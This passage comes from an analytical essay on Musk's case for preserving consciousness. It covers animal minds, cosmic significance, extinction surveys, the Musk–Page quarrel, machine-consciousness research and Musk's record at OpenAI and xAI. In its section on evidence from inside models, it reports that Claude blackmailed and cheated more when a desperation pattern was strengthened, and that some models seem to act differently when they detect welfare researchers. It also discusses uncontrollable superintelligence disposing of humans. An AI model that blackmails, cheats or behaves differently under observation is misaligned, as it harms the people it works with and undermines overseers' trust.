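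Earth is probably such a planet. In 2024 a group of scientists and philosophers signed the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which describes strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects. Mills and colleagues add evidence of animal intelligence, such as crows using tools and wolves following another animal's gaze. A comparative study they cite found no higher mental ability in humans that lacks a precursor in other species. Intelligent behaviour doesn't prove that an animal feels anything, but it makes a sharp division between humans and other animals harder to defend.

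The last common ancestor of octopuses and mammals was probably a tiny marine worm. If octopuses are conscious, then either consciousness evolved at least twice on Earth or the worm already had it. Either way, consciousness would seem fairly easy for animals to evolve, however unlikely they are to develop technology like radio telescopes.

This changes which events count as threats to consciousness. The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago did not end consciousness, although SpaceX warns investors about the fate of the dinosaurs. Mammals survived, and so did one group of dinosaurs, the birds. An engineered disease that killed every human might leave almost every other species alive. Mills and colleagues cite estimates that the biosphere, or at least its land plants, will last for another 1 to 1.9 billion years, so conscious animals could live on Earth for most of that time with or without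 us.

Musk has a good answer to this in the very long run. The Sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable, and conscious life can leave only if a technological species takes it. But another such species may have a billion years to evolve, and whether one would is the same dispute about hard steps. Our extinction would probably doom Earth's other animals eventually if human-like intelligence was an extraordinary fluke, but they might get another chance to leave if it was a likely result of the planet's development.

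He could also defend only the narrower claim that rich or reflective consciousness is rare. But then "consciousness" would be the wrong word for what he wants to save, and he would have to explain why a chimpanzee's experience counts for so much less.

### Does being alone make us important?

If Musk is right and Earth has the only conscious life anywhere, then we are enormously significant, argues the Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane in *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (2014). Kahane thinks people who look at the night sky and feel that they can't matter are confusing size with value. How significant something is depends on how much value it has compared with everything else. Empty space and burning gas have no value of their own, so if there is no other life, nearly everything of value in the universe is on this planet. If the universe is full of intelligent beings, we may indeed be insignificant.

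This is close to what Musk means when he compares consciousness to a candle. It links his first two claims, since rarity would itself make consciousness more significant. But there are several ways to argue against it.

One reply to Kahane is to distinguish our share of the universe's value from the amount of value in our lives. If every alien died tomorrow, our share would jump to 100%, but our lives would be exactly as good as before. A child's pain is no less bad because a billion other children exist. On this view, our extinction would be just as bad in a crowded universe as in an empty one, and Kahane's argument is about our rank and gives us no more reason to survive. I think this is the strongest reply, but it is less convincing to people who value variety. They may think the last speakers of a language, or the last animals of a species, have a special importance they wouldn't have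 if there were plenty of others.

Another reply is that significance requires power, and that humans make no difference on a cosmic scale because we have affected only one planet and a little of the space around it. In a later paper, *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, Kahane answers that importance depends on the difference something makes to value. A part can add value to the whole that contains it without having a causal effect on the rest. Humanity could therefore matter on a cosmic scale without ever leaving Earth, which somewhat weakens the case for SpaceX.

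Kahane's reasoning also applies to anything on Earth that has value. If animals are conscious and their lives have value, they share in the significance, so it belongs to Earth's life as a whole.

### If others would take our place

Being alone clearly matters in the case where others, if they existed, would do what we fail to do. Losing the only hospital on an island is worse than losing one of ten, because the other nine could take its patients. A total utilitarian who wants the galaxies full of happy lives can think about extinction in the same way, by asking whether somebody else would fill the space if we disappeared.

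Let *V* be the value of everything humanity could achieve in space, and let *q* be the probability that others would fill the same space with equal value if we died out. The expected loss of value in space from our extinction is then (1 − *q*)*V*, since others would replace all of *V* with probability *q* and none of it otherwise. If we are certainly alone, *q* is zero and the expected loss is *V*. If *q* is 50%, the expected loss is half of *V*, and if *q* is 90%, it is a tenth.

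The calculation leaves out the deaths of people now alive and everything Earth would lose before anyone arrived, and nobody could replace these losses. On a person-affecting view, those deaths are most of what makes extinction bad, so *q* hardly matters.

The two main models give very different values for *q*. Sandberg and colleagues estimate a 39–85% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, which would mean *q* is at most 15–61%. It is probably lower, since others might be too far away or not want to expand. In the model of Hanson and colleagues, loud civilisations eventually fill all of space, so *q* is close to 1 if their lives are as good as ours would be. Someone who gave equal weight to a *q* of 30% and a *q* of 95% would use the average, 62.5%, and put the expected loss at 37.5% of *V*.

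For the expansion aim, then, Musk's advice to assume that we are alone, which in effect sets *q* to zero, does little harm. If the true figure is 62.5%, he overstates the loss by a factor of less than three, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in *V*. Even if *q* were 99%, Bostrom's smaller estimate of the people who could live in our supercluster at any one time would shrink only from 10²³ to 10²¹, so a total utilitarian doesn't need the first claim to be probable.

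The assumption of "equal value" is even more uncertain. Suppose others would create *r* times the value that we would. The expected loss becomes (1 − *qr*)*V*. If *q* is 90% and the others would do only half as well as us, the loss is 55% of *V*. If they would fill space with misery half as bad as our future would be good, *r* is −0.5 and the loss is 145% of *V*, because our survival would also have prevented that misery. If they would do 20% better than us, the loss is negative, and a strict total utilitarian would have to expect a better future without us. We know nothing about the ethics of aliens, so most people assume that *r* is about 1 or that human values are best.

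The preservation aim is much more sensitive to whether we are alone. If even one other conscious species will last, on Earth or elsewhere, consciousness will survive our extinction. Someone who cares only that consciousness continues somewhere should therefore multiply the risk on Earth by the chance that nothing else is conscious, including other animals on Earth. If that chance is 1%, only 1% of the original concern remains. For this aim, Musk does need his first claim, and it must be about consciousness rather than technology.

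### What people think of extinction

Most people don't seem to share the view that makes *V* so important. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) first asked 183 Americans about human extinction, and 78% called it bad. The average answer was near the middle of the scale on whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence.

Schubert and colleagues then adapted Derek Parfit's comparison. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everybody. The researchers used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more believable. Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% and 100% dead. Those who chose the second judged extinction to be "uniquely bad".

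Other groups saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile without killing them. A third included a reminder that survivors could go on to have a long future, and in a fourth, survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table gives the share of each group that found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People most concerned with existential risk (71) |
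|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long future | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Very long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and tend to forget the future unless someone mentions it. The zebra result and the British sterility result fit this explanation, but the effect of sterility in the American sample was smaller and not statistically significant. The last version makes the future long and wonderful and also includes a warning that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so we can't tell how much each part contributed.

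The percentages also leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes differently, including about a third of the Oxford students who saw the plain question. The people concerned with existential risk came mainly from an effective altruism newsletter and similar online groups, so their answers show what committed supporters believe but reveal little about why.

Musk asks his audience to accept that extinction would be worse if humans are alone. These experiments don't show whether people agree, because none of the versions mentioned aliens. Researchers could easily test this by telling half the participants that the universe is full of other civilisations.

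More recent surveys suggest that people can regard extinction as bad, and even fairly likely, without wanting to do "everything possible" about it. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that between 66% and 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction within a century would be bad. The median participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5% in the United States and 15% in China. The median American in one of those samples said the chance would have to be 30% for prevention to become society's highest priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

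Coleman and colleagues asked 251 Americans to rank eight social goals. Preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The researchers also tried to change people's minds by first asking some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered the median chance of extinction that participants required to make its prevention the top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but had no significant effect on how highly people ranked preventing extinction against other goals.

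## Whose consciousness counts: humans or machines

Even if humans are alone in the galaxy, they may not be the only ones who can take consciousness to the stars, because they are building AI. If AI can have experiences, machines might keep consciousness going for billions of years after the last human died. If it can't, machines that replaced humanity would end the consciousness Musk wants to extend, even if they settled every star in the galaxy. Whether replacing humanity with machines would serve or defeat Musk's aim therefore depends on whether AI can be conscious, which nobody yet knows how to establish.

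### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk argued about this with Larry Page, the co-founder of Google and his friend for more than a decade. The biographer Walter Isaacson gives the fullest account of the philosophical side in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (2023), which places the quarrel at Musk's 2013 birthday party in Napa Valley, California. Musk argued that AI without safeguards might make humans irrelevant or even extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence or even consciousness, since that would simply be the next stage of evolution.

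Musk replied that human consciousness was a precious flicker of light that people should not let go out. Page thought this was sentimental nonsense, and asked why consciousness in a machine would be any less valuable. He accused Musk of being a "specist", someone biased in favour of his own species, and Musk answered, "Well, yes, I am pro-human."

In the New York Times article *Ego, fear and money*, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) date the quarrel to July 2015, on the first night of a three-day party for Musk's 44th birthday. They interviewed more than 80 people, including two who had been at the party. Musk also gave the year as 2015 when he testified in April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*.

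The later date has better support, although it also suited Musk's case. He told the jury that OpenAI, which he co-founded at the end of 2015, exists "because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'". Musk and Page may well have had the argument more than once. Isaacson describes Musk repeatedly raising the dangers of AI in late-night conversations at Page's house, so he may have merged several of them into one evening.

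The accounts also differ on what the two men disagreed about. In Metz and colleagues' version, Page predicted that humans would merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would then compete for resources until the best won. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Consciousness doesn't come up. In Isaacson's version, Page argued that a conscious machine would matter as much as a conscious human, a claim about value that doesn't depend on which intelligence wins.

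Someone could accept one of these positions and reject the other, because winning a contest for resources doesn't require feeling anything. An essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* finds two similar ideas among technologists untroubled by human extinction. One is that digital consciousness is worth as much as biological consciousness, and the other is a version of "might makes right".

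Page's insult, usually spelled "speciesist", comes from "speciesism", a term the psychologist Richard Ryder coined in 1970 and Peter Singer made famous in his writing on animals. Singer argues that a being's interests count if it can suffer, whatever its species. By that standard, Page's charge is fair only if the machines can feel something.

Musk could have replied that machines might not be conscious. His concern for consciousness would then have been reason enough to oppose Page, at least until somebody showed that machines have experiences. Instead, he said that he liked humanity. Loyalty to one's own species is respectable, like loyalty to one's family, but it differs from concern for consciousness. None of the five claims behind Musk's mission includes it.

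### From boot loader to sentient sun

Musk has commented publicly on machine minds since at least 3 August 2014, when he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduces a post from the same day in which he hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for superintelligence, but said that this was, unfortunately, "increasingly probable". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer, loads its operating system and hands over control, so in the metaphor humanity's only lasting achievement is to start its successor.

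On 2 April 2025, according to Arena's *The Silicon Man*, Musk wrote that it "increasingly appears" that humanity is such a boot loader. This time he did not write "hope" or "unfortunately". He may have left them out to keep the post short, but it reads more like resignation than a warning.

Between these two posts, Musk began to speak of digital consciousness as desirable. *Elon Musk says his religion is 'one of curiosity'* (Mollman, 2024) quotes him telling the Full Send Podcast in 2022 that people should have more children and "probably have digital consciousness, too". He added, "More people, more thinking equals more consciousness." That equation is doubtful. If thinking were the same as consciousness, every improvement in AI would extend the light, and nobody would need to ask whether the machines felt anything.

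He didn't keep to this view consistently. In the spring of 2023, according to Isaacson, he asked how people could make sure that "human consciousness survives" AI. In January 2024 he told the commentator Ben Shapiro that the world needed more conscious beings and "therefore, we need more humans". He also described humanity itself as the candle. Shapiro had asked how to avoid nihilism, so Musk had no particular reason to bring up machines, but his argument was incomplete if machines could supply the extra consciousness.

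By February 2026, Musk was proposing a "sentient sun" in his memo on the purchase of xAI. Fox News recounts that Dario Amodei, head of the rival AI company Anthropic, told The New York Times, "We don't know if the models are conscious". In March 2026, a post on X summarised this remark and mentioned "symptoms of anxiety" in Anthropic's model Claude. Musk jokingly replied, "He's projecting", according to *Tech company at odds with Pentagon warns its AI possibly gained consciousness* (Norman-Diamond, 2026).

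In his reply, Musk makes fun of Amodei but doesn't commit to a theory of consciousness. He has also posted that consciousness is either an illusion or present everywhere by degrees. If so, Claude has as much of a claim to it as Musk's own chatbot, Grok.

### The interview with Dwarkesh Patel

In early 2026, Musk gave his longest answer on humans and AI to podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Stripe co-founder John Collison. In the transcript, *Elon Musk*, Patel points out that Grok will be on the ship to Mars too, and asks why a hostile AI would not follow the settlers there. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis had raised the same objection with Musk more than a decade earlier and, according to Metz and colleagues, left him speechless.

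"I'm not sure AI is the main risk I'm worried about," Musk said. "The important thing is consciousness." He expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in perhaps five or six years, and human intelligence to eventually make up less than 1% of the total. Patel then asked whether SpaceX's mission was for AIs on Mars to continue the light of consciousness even if something happened to the humans. "Yeah," Musk replied, adding that he was "very pro-human" and wanted humans to be "along for the ride".

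Musk did not expect humans to be in charge. If there were a million times more silicon intelligence than biological, he said, it would be "foolish" to assume that people could control it. They could try to give AI good values, and the best he could think of was xAI's mission of understanding the universe. He reasoned that an AI with this goal must be curious, and that a curious AI would keep humans because they are more interesting than rocks. Wiping them out, he argued, would free resources for only a tiny number of extra robots, and the AI would never find out how humanity might have developed.

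Patel objected that humans may be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into. Musk replied that robots would do most of the colonising anyway, but many copies of the same robot would add little of interest. Patel then suggested that the AI could make a million varieties of robot and leave the humans on Earth. Musk didn't dispute this, but said only that humans would not control something vastly more intelligent than themselves. Earlier he had admitted that he was talking about probabilities, not certainties.

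His comparison with chimpanzees is not very reassuring either. He said that humans could have exterminated them but had set up protected zones instead. But chimpanzees are endangered, and people have cut down much of their forest. Curiosity doesn't guarantee kindness, since scientists are often curious about the mice they experiment on. A curious AI might also keep a few thousand humans for study, which would work against the goal of expanding human consciousness.

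The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises a further problem in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. He notes that an AI trying to understand where humanity will go would find the question easiest if the answer were "nowhere". An AI that valued understanding for its own sake might therefore prefer a simpler universe with no people in it.

Mowshowitz concludes that Musk "does not seem so concerned about whether humans survive" and will be content as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. He stops short of calling Musk a successionist, someone who wants AI to replace humanity, because Musk would still prefer humans to survive.

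The transcript supports part of this. Musk accepted that AIs could continue the light of consciousness without people, but as a consolation in a scenario Patel had put to him. He spent much of the conversation explaining why AI would want to keep humans and "expand human consciousness". His prediction that humans will lose control also doesn't mean he wants them to.

Mowshowitz is too generous in reading Musk as requiring the surviving AIs to be conscious. In the crucial sentence, Musk says only that a future with intelligence in it is good, and that it would "ideally" include human intelligence and consciousness. He had just called consciousness "more of a debatable thing", and for the next few minutes he switched between "intelligence" and "consciousness". If he meant the sentence literally, a universe of intelligent machines that feel nothing would count as a success.

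Musk probably didn't. He also said that understanding requires intelligence "and, I think," consciousness. On that view, an AI that fulfilled xAI's mission would have to be conscious, and the problem would disappear. But this assumes an answer to the question in dispute. A program could discover a new law of physics whose predictions were all correct, and people would still not know whether the program had experienced anything.

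### Four futures

The table sets out the possibilities, assuming that AI lasts and spreads in all four.

| | AI is conscious | AI is not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Humans survive | Preservation: yes, in two kinds of mind. Expansion: yes, perhaps vast. Understanding: yes, for both. | Preservation: yes, while humans last. Expansion: only through living beings. Understanding: yes, with AI as a tool. |
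| Humans die out | Preservation: yes, while the machines last. Expansion: yes, perhaps vast. Understanding: yes, but no human shares in it. | Preservation: no, unless animals survive. Expansion: no. Understanding: no, if it requires experience. |

In the left-hand column, losing humanity seems to do little harm to the three aims, which was Page's point. But by Musk's argument for insurance, two kinds of conscious mind protect consciousness better than one, just as two planets do. A disease that killed every human would leave computers running, and humans might be unharmed by a fault that every copy of an AI shared. Someone who cared only about preserving consciousness would therefore still want to keep humans. The table also leaves out the deaths themselves, and on a person-affecting view conscious successors wouldn't make up for those.

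Bostrom described the bottom right-hand cell in *Superintelligence* as "a Disneyland without children". He imagined a society far more advanced than ours, full of intricate and intelligent structures, in which nobody was conscious and so nobody benefited.

This outcome could happen without anyone choosing it. Bostrom supposed that digital minds might compete in an economy where they could hand over their mental tasks, one at a time, to cheaper specialised programs. If conscious minds did some tasks less efficiently, competition would gradually remove them until no experience was left. In the New York Times account, Page was happy for the best intelligence to win. This possibility is awkward for that view, because competition selects for performance and would preserve experience only if it helped.

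The two cells in the bottom row might look identical from a distance, because both could contain the million satellites SpaceX wants to launch, a city of robots on Mars and, eventually, a civilisation using all the Sun's energy.

Musk has also worked on merging humans with machines, which doesn't fit the table. Roytburg reports that Musk testified that the goal of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, is "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis". Page also expected people to merge with machines. But merging doesn't avoid the problem, because a brain replaced piece by piece with electronics would belong on the left of the table if electronics can support experience, and on the right if they can't.

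### The evidence on machine consciousness

The best-known method for assessing consciousness in machines looks at how they work and largely ignores the words they produce. In a 2023 report, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues asked what a computer would need to be conscious under each of several scientific theories. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious when the mind also represents itself as being in that state.

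*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) recounts that the team derived 14 "indicators" from such theories. The team concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building systems that would satisfy the indicators. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) adds that the team found no system with more than a few indicators, though developers could probably build most of the indicators with existing techniques. AI has changed a great deal since 2023, so the finding about technical barriers holds up better today than the conclusion that no system was conscious.

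An indicator raises the probability of consciousness without proving it. The team set out the method more formally in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), which recommends using indicators to adjust one's confidence that a particular system is conscious. The size of the adjustment depends on a prior assumption. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) notes that the 2023 report adopted computational functionalism as a working hypothesis. This is the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever material performs them.

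Suppose someone thinks functionalism has a 50% chance of being true and that, if it is true, a system with many indicators has a 40% chance of being conscious. Together, these estimates contribute 20% to their confidence that the system is conscious. Even if a machine had all 14 indicators, this contribution could not exceed 50%. The 2025 paper argues that the method can also accommodate other theories, but each theory has its own requirements.

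Critics of the indicators think a system could have them without being conscious. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) describes a hypothetical "perfect mirror", a system with global broadcasting, self-monitoring and very persuasive reports of an inner life. Its apparent life story depends entirely on outside infrastructure, and no single part of it has a history of its own that other equipment couldn't replace. It is doubtful that a replaceable history rules out experience, since a person who lost all their memories could still feel pain. But the objection would apply to many copies of an AI running on interchangeable satellites.

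The neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects the functionalist assumption. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. According to O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, one of Seth's reasons is that some neurons interact directly with the body's metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to simulate metabolism too.

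O'Connor's title makes a stronger claim than Seth does. Seth considers conscious AI unlikely on current trajectories but more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. Kleiner replies in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If engineers could build those properties into a machine, Seth's account would imply that machine consciousness is harder to achieve, but would not rule it out.

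If Seth is right, the "sentient sun" would not be sentient, at least if it consisted of ordinary chips running programs like Grok. Bostrom's larger estimate of how many people could live in space would also be in doubt, although he was counting simulated human minds, which are quite different from chatbots. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, quoted in the Digital Minds Newsletter (2026), thinks that if functionalism is true, copying a whole brain is "a more likely path to artificial consciousness" than language models. The company Eon Systems announced in 2026 that it had copied a fruit fly's brain. Critics reply that the simulated body, not the copied brain, produces much of the fly's behaviour.

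Asking machines whether they are conscious doesn't help much. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings, so a model might claim to be conscious simply because humans do. Companies also train their models how to talk about themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* describes an experiment that tried to get round this by examining models' internal workings as they answered, as a kind of lie detector. The results looked like honesty when models claimed to be conscious and like lying when they denied it. But a model could have learned that pattern from human text too, since people who say they aren't conscious are nearly always lying or joking.

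Evidence from inside the models is more informative, though it is hard to interpret. Anthropic's researchers identified 171 internal patterns in one version of Claude that work like emotions, the newsletter reports. When they strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model blackmailed and cheated more often, and when they strengthened the one for calm, it did so less often. This shows that the patterns influence what the model does, but not that it feels desperate, and the researchers didn't claim that it does.

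Anthropic also found that two of its newer models were unusually sceptical of their own self-reports and asked for those reports to be checked against their internal states. Mowshowitz pointed to measurements suggesting that the same models appear happier once they detect that welfare researchers are questioning them.

Experts disagree widely about whether AI is conscious or soon will be. The newsletter reports that the biologist Richard Dawkins spent three days talking to Claude and told it, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are." Seth thinks Dawkins is very likely wrong. According to *AI and Consciousness*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2025 that AI systems are already conscious, while in 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25%. Chalmers has since surveyed the available tests and concluded that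 none can settle whether an AI is conscious and that the evidence on both sides is weak.

### Acting before anyone knows

This uncertainty affects the three aims very differently. Let *p* be the probability that the machines replacing humanity would be conscious. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out all humans and animals this century. The chance that consciousness ends in this way is then 10% × (1 − *p*), or 7.5% if *p* is 25%. At that value, the possibility of conscious successors reduces the risk by only a quarter, so someone who aims to preserve consciousness should oppose replacement almost as strongly as if machines could never be conscious.

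For expansion, by contrast, the calculation favors machines. Bostrom's estimate with simulated people is 10¹⁵ times larger than his estimate without them. Even if *p* were only one in a million, a universe of machines would on average contain a billion times as many conscious lives as one settled only by biological humans. A total utilitarian who had to choose between the two would apparently have to choose the machines, even at those odds. Most people would see such a fanatical result as a reason to distrust the calculation.

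Nobody has to make that choice soon. Humans could survive, study whether machines can be conscious, and create digital minds later if they can. By Bostrom's arithmetic, a century of delay would use up one ten-millionth of a future that lasts a billion years. So even someone who only wanted as many worthwhile conscious lives as possible should wait, provided that a century of research reduced the chance of a universe full of unfeeling machines by more than one in ten million.

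If Musk is right that understanding requires consciousness, waiting would also help the search for understanding, because an unconscious successor would end that search. But waiting works only if humans keep control of what AI does for the next hundred years, and Musk expects them to lose it much sooner.

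## Musk's decisions on AI set against the rationale

Musk expects people to lose control of AI and thinks Earth may have the only conscious life in the universe. Anyone who believes both has a strong reason to put AI ahead of almost everything else. What he should do about AI depends on which version of the rationale he holds.

If Musk followed Bostrom's utilitarian reasoning, he would put safety before speed and support pauses and regulation even when they cost his companies money. If his aim were to preserve consciousness, he would refuse to build any AI that might wipe out humanity, unless he was confident that animals or conscious machines would survive. Only the aim of expanding consciousness could justify building AI as fast as possible, and only if he were nearly certain that the machines would be conscious and enjoy their lives.

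In March 2024 Musk said he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton that AI had a 10% or 20% chance of ending humanity, and in February 2025 he told Joe Rogan that the chance of annihilation was 20%. The higher figure is 2,000 times Ord's estimate of the risk of extinction from natural causes over the next century. By Bostrom's way of weighing delay against risk, a six-month pause would be worthwhile in a future that lasts a billion years if it lowered the risk from AI by more than one in two billion.

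### Hassabis's objection

Musk learned of the problem in 2012, when Demis Hassabis visited SpaceX. In Isaacson's account, Musk explained that going to Mars might preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, because machines might become superintelligent and decide to dispose of people. In the New York Times version, which Gizmodo retells, Hassabis said the Mars plan would work only if such machines didn't follow people there. Musk's aim in that version was to escape "overpopulation and other dangers on Earth", with no mention of consciousness.

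If Hassabis was right, rockets could not protect consciousness from AI, and someone who wanted to preserve it should have moved money and effort from Mars to AI safety. Musk kept building rockets and put $5 million into DeepMind, Hassabis's company, to monitor it. A small shareholder may find out what a company is doing but can't stop it, and the investment helps the company move faster.

At the end of 2013, Musk heard that Google was planning to buy DeepMind. He and the investor Luke Nosek tried to raise money to stop the sale, and he told Hassabis that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". He objected to the owner rather than the research, but that could still follow from the rationale. Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that Musk testified in 2026 that Larry Page had said it would be fine for AI to wipe out humanity as long as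 AI survived. Google completed the deal in January 2014 and set up a safety council with Musk as a member. The council met once, at SpaceX, and Musk thought it was worthless.

Later that year, two months after recommending *Superintelligence*, Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. He compared developing it to summoning a demon and suggested that governments should oversee it. He had no AI company to promote at the time, though he may have resented his recent defeat by Google.

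Musk says he also warned President Obama about AI in person in May 2015. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked him at the 2026 trial whether anyone else had ever claimed that the meeting was about AI safety. Musk had described the meeting the same way to Isaacson before he sued OpenAI, so he probably didn't invent the story for the jury, but both accounts depend on his word.

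### Founding OpenAI and losing it

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). Altman thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if AI was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should develop it first. Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation. They announced OpenAI that December as a non-profit research lab.

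According to Isaacson, they justified it by concluding that many independent AI systems would keep each other in check, and so be safer than a few controlled by large companies. Hassabis wanted a single team of the best researchers who could take their time. According to Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, quoted in a LessWrong post titled *Book review*, he was angry that Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman had listened to DeepMind's plans at its safety meeting at SpaceX and then used them to "double-cross him".

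Neither side was obviously right about whether one lab or several would be safer. Several labs can restrain each other, but competition gives each a reason to hurry. A lab without rivals has time to be careful, though its owner may not want to be. The choice of a non-profit, to which Musk gave about $38 million, suggests that he wasn't mainly after money.

In 2016 Musk wrote in an email that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that if it won, its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" would be really bad news. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* also credits him with the words "Demis could create an AGI dictatorship" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can do most of what people can). Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's other founders, wrote those words in 2017. They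 were describing Musk's fear back to him, saying they shared it, and using it to argue against him.

By then OpenAI's leaders had realised that they needed far more computing power than donations could buy. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that AGI might take less than $10 billion of hardware, according to OpenAI's timeline of the dispute. That month Musk called AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization". Benzinga mentions this warning alongside his investments in DeepMind, OpenAI and another AI company, Vicarious. Over the next two months Musk negotiated to take charge of a for-profit OpenAI.

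Musk wanted most of OpenAI's shares. Altman testified that Musk first suggested 90%, DW reports. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* says the founders considered giving him a majority and almost unlimited control. In an email titled "Honest Thoughts", Sutskever and Brockman warned that he could end up with "unilateral absolute control" of AGI, The Decoder reports. They reasoned that OpenAI existed to prevent an AI dictatorship, so it shouldn't adopt a structure that would let Musk become the dictator.

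According to his opponents, Musk linked his demand for majority equity in OpenAI to Mars. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) claims that he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a self-sustaining city there and said he needed and deserved majority equity. Brockman testified to the same effect, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Wanted $80 Billion To Colonise Mars*. Altman told the court that when the founders asked what would happen if Musk died while in control, Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children", as Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports.

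These witnesses had a great deal to lose. Brockman's stake in OpenAI is worth almost $30 billion. The claims about the $80 billion and the children appear in the later commentary in OpenAI's post, not in the 2017 notes it reproduces. The "Honest Thoughts" email is better evidence because Musk received it at the time, years before the lawsuit.

If the Mars story is accurate, Musk's priorities were the reverse of those his warnings imply. He would have been treating AGI as a way to pay for the settlement, although by Hassabis's argument the settlement couldn't survive AGI that went wrong. Brockman noted this tension in his journal in November 2017, where he recorded a talk with Shivon Zilis, Musk's link to OpenAI, about why Musk would not risk his own money or give up on Mars. If Musk really thought that AGI would come first and "change everything", he wrote, "then why not?"

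Musk had a partial excuse, because his fortune was mostly shares in Tesla and SpaceX, and Tesla was struggling to produce its Model 3 car. But Brockman's question is still a good one, because Musk did not need to give up Mars altogether to put a few hundred million dollars into AI safety.

After the talks failed, Musk proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, but the others refused. He told them in January 2018 that they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and he left the board in February to work on AGI at Tesla. Fortune (2024) quotes an email from that December in which he wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He complained in these messages that OpenAI was too slow and had too little money, whereas someone who put safety before speed would have worried more about how it would use the money.

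### A pause and a new company

Musk registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023. Less than two weeks later he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In April he told the xAI team to build a program that could write code, a chatbot to compete with OpenAI's and, eventually, a truth-seeking AGI.

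He didn't break the letter's terms, because xAI had no model close to GPT-4. Its chatbot Grok first appeared that November and was weaker. But a pause that stopped only the leaders would have suited a newcomer, so his signature doesn't show whether he was worried about AI or wanted time to catch up. He told Isaacson in March that getting to Mars was "now far more pressing", and added that he also needed to make AI safe. He was still treating Mars as an escape from AI, a decade after Hassabis gave him a reason to doubt that it could be one.

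His support for California's SB 1047 is harder to explain as self-interest. The bill would have required companies to write and follow a safety plan for any model that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut the model down. It would also have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. On 26 August 2024, Musk posted that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass it. xAI was then assembling one of the world's largest computing clusters in Memphis, so the law would almost certainly have applied to xAI. Posting took little effort and Musk did not campaign for the bill, but he could have stayed silent. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

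### What xAI did about safety

Musk could have applied the same principle inside his company without waiting for a law. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI joined other developers in promising to publish a safety framework. It released a draft in February 2025 that covered only future models, then missed its own May deadline for the final version. In July it launched Grok 4 without the safety report that its main competitors usually publish. xAI published both the report and the final framework in August.

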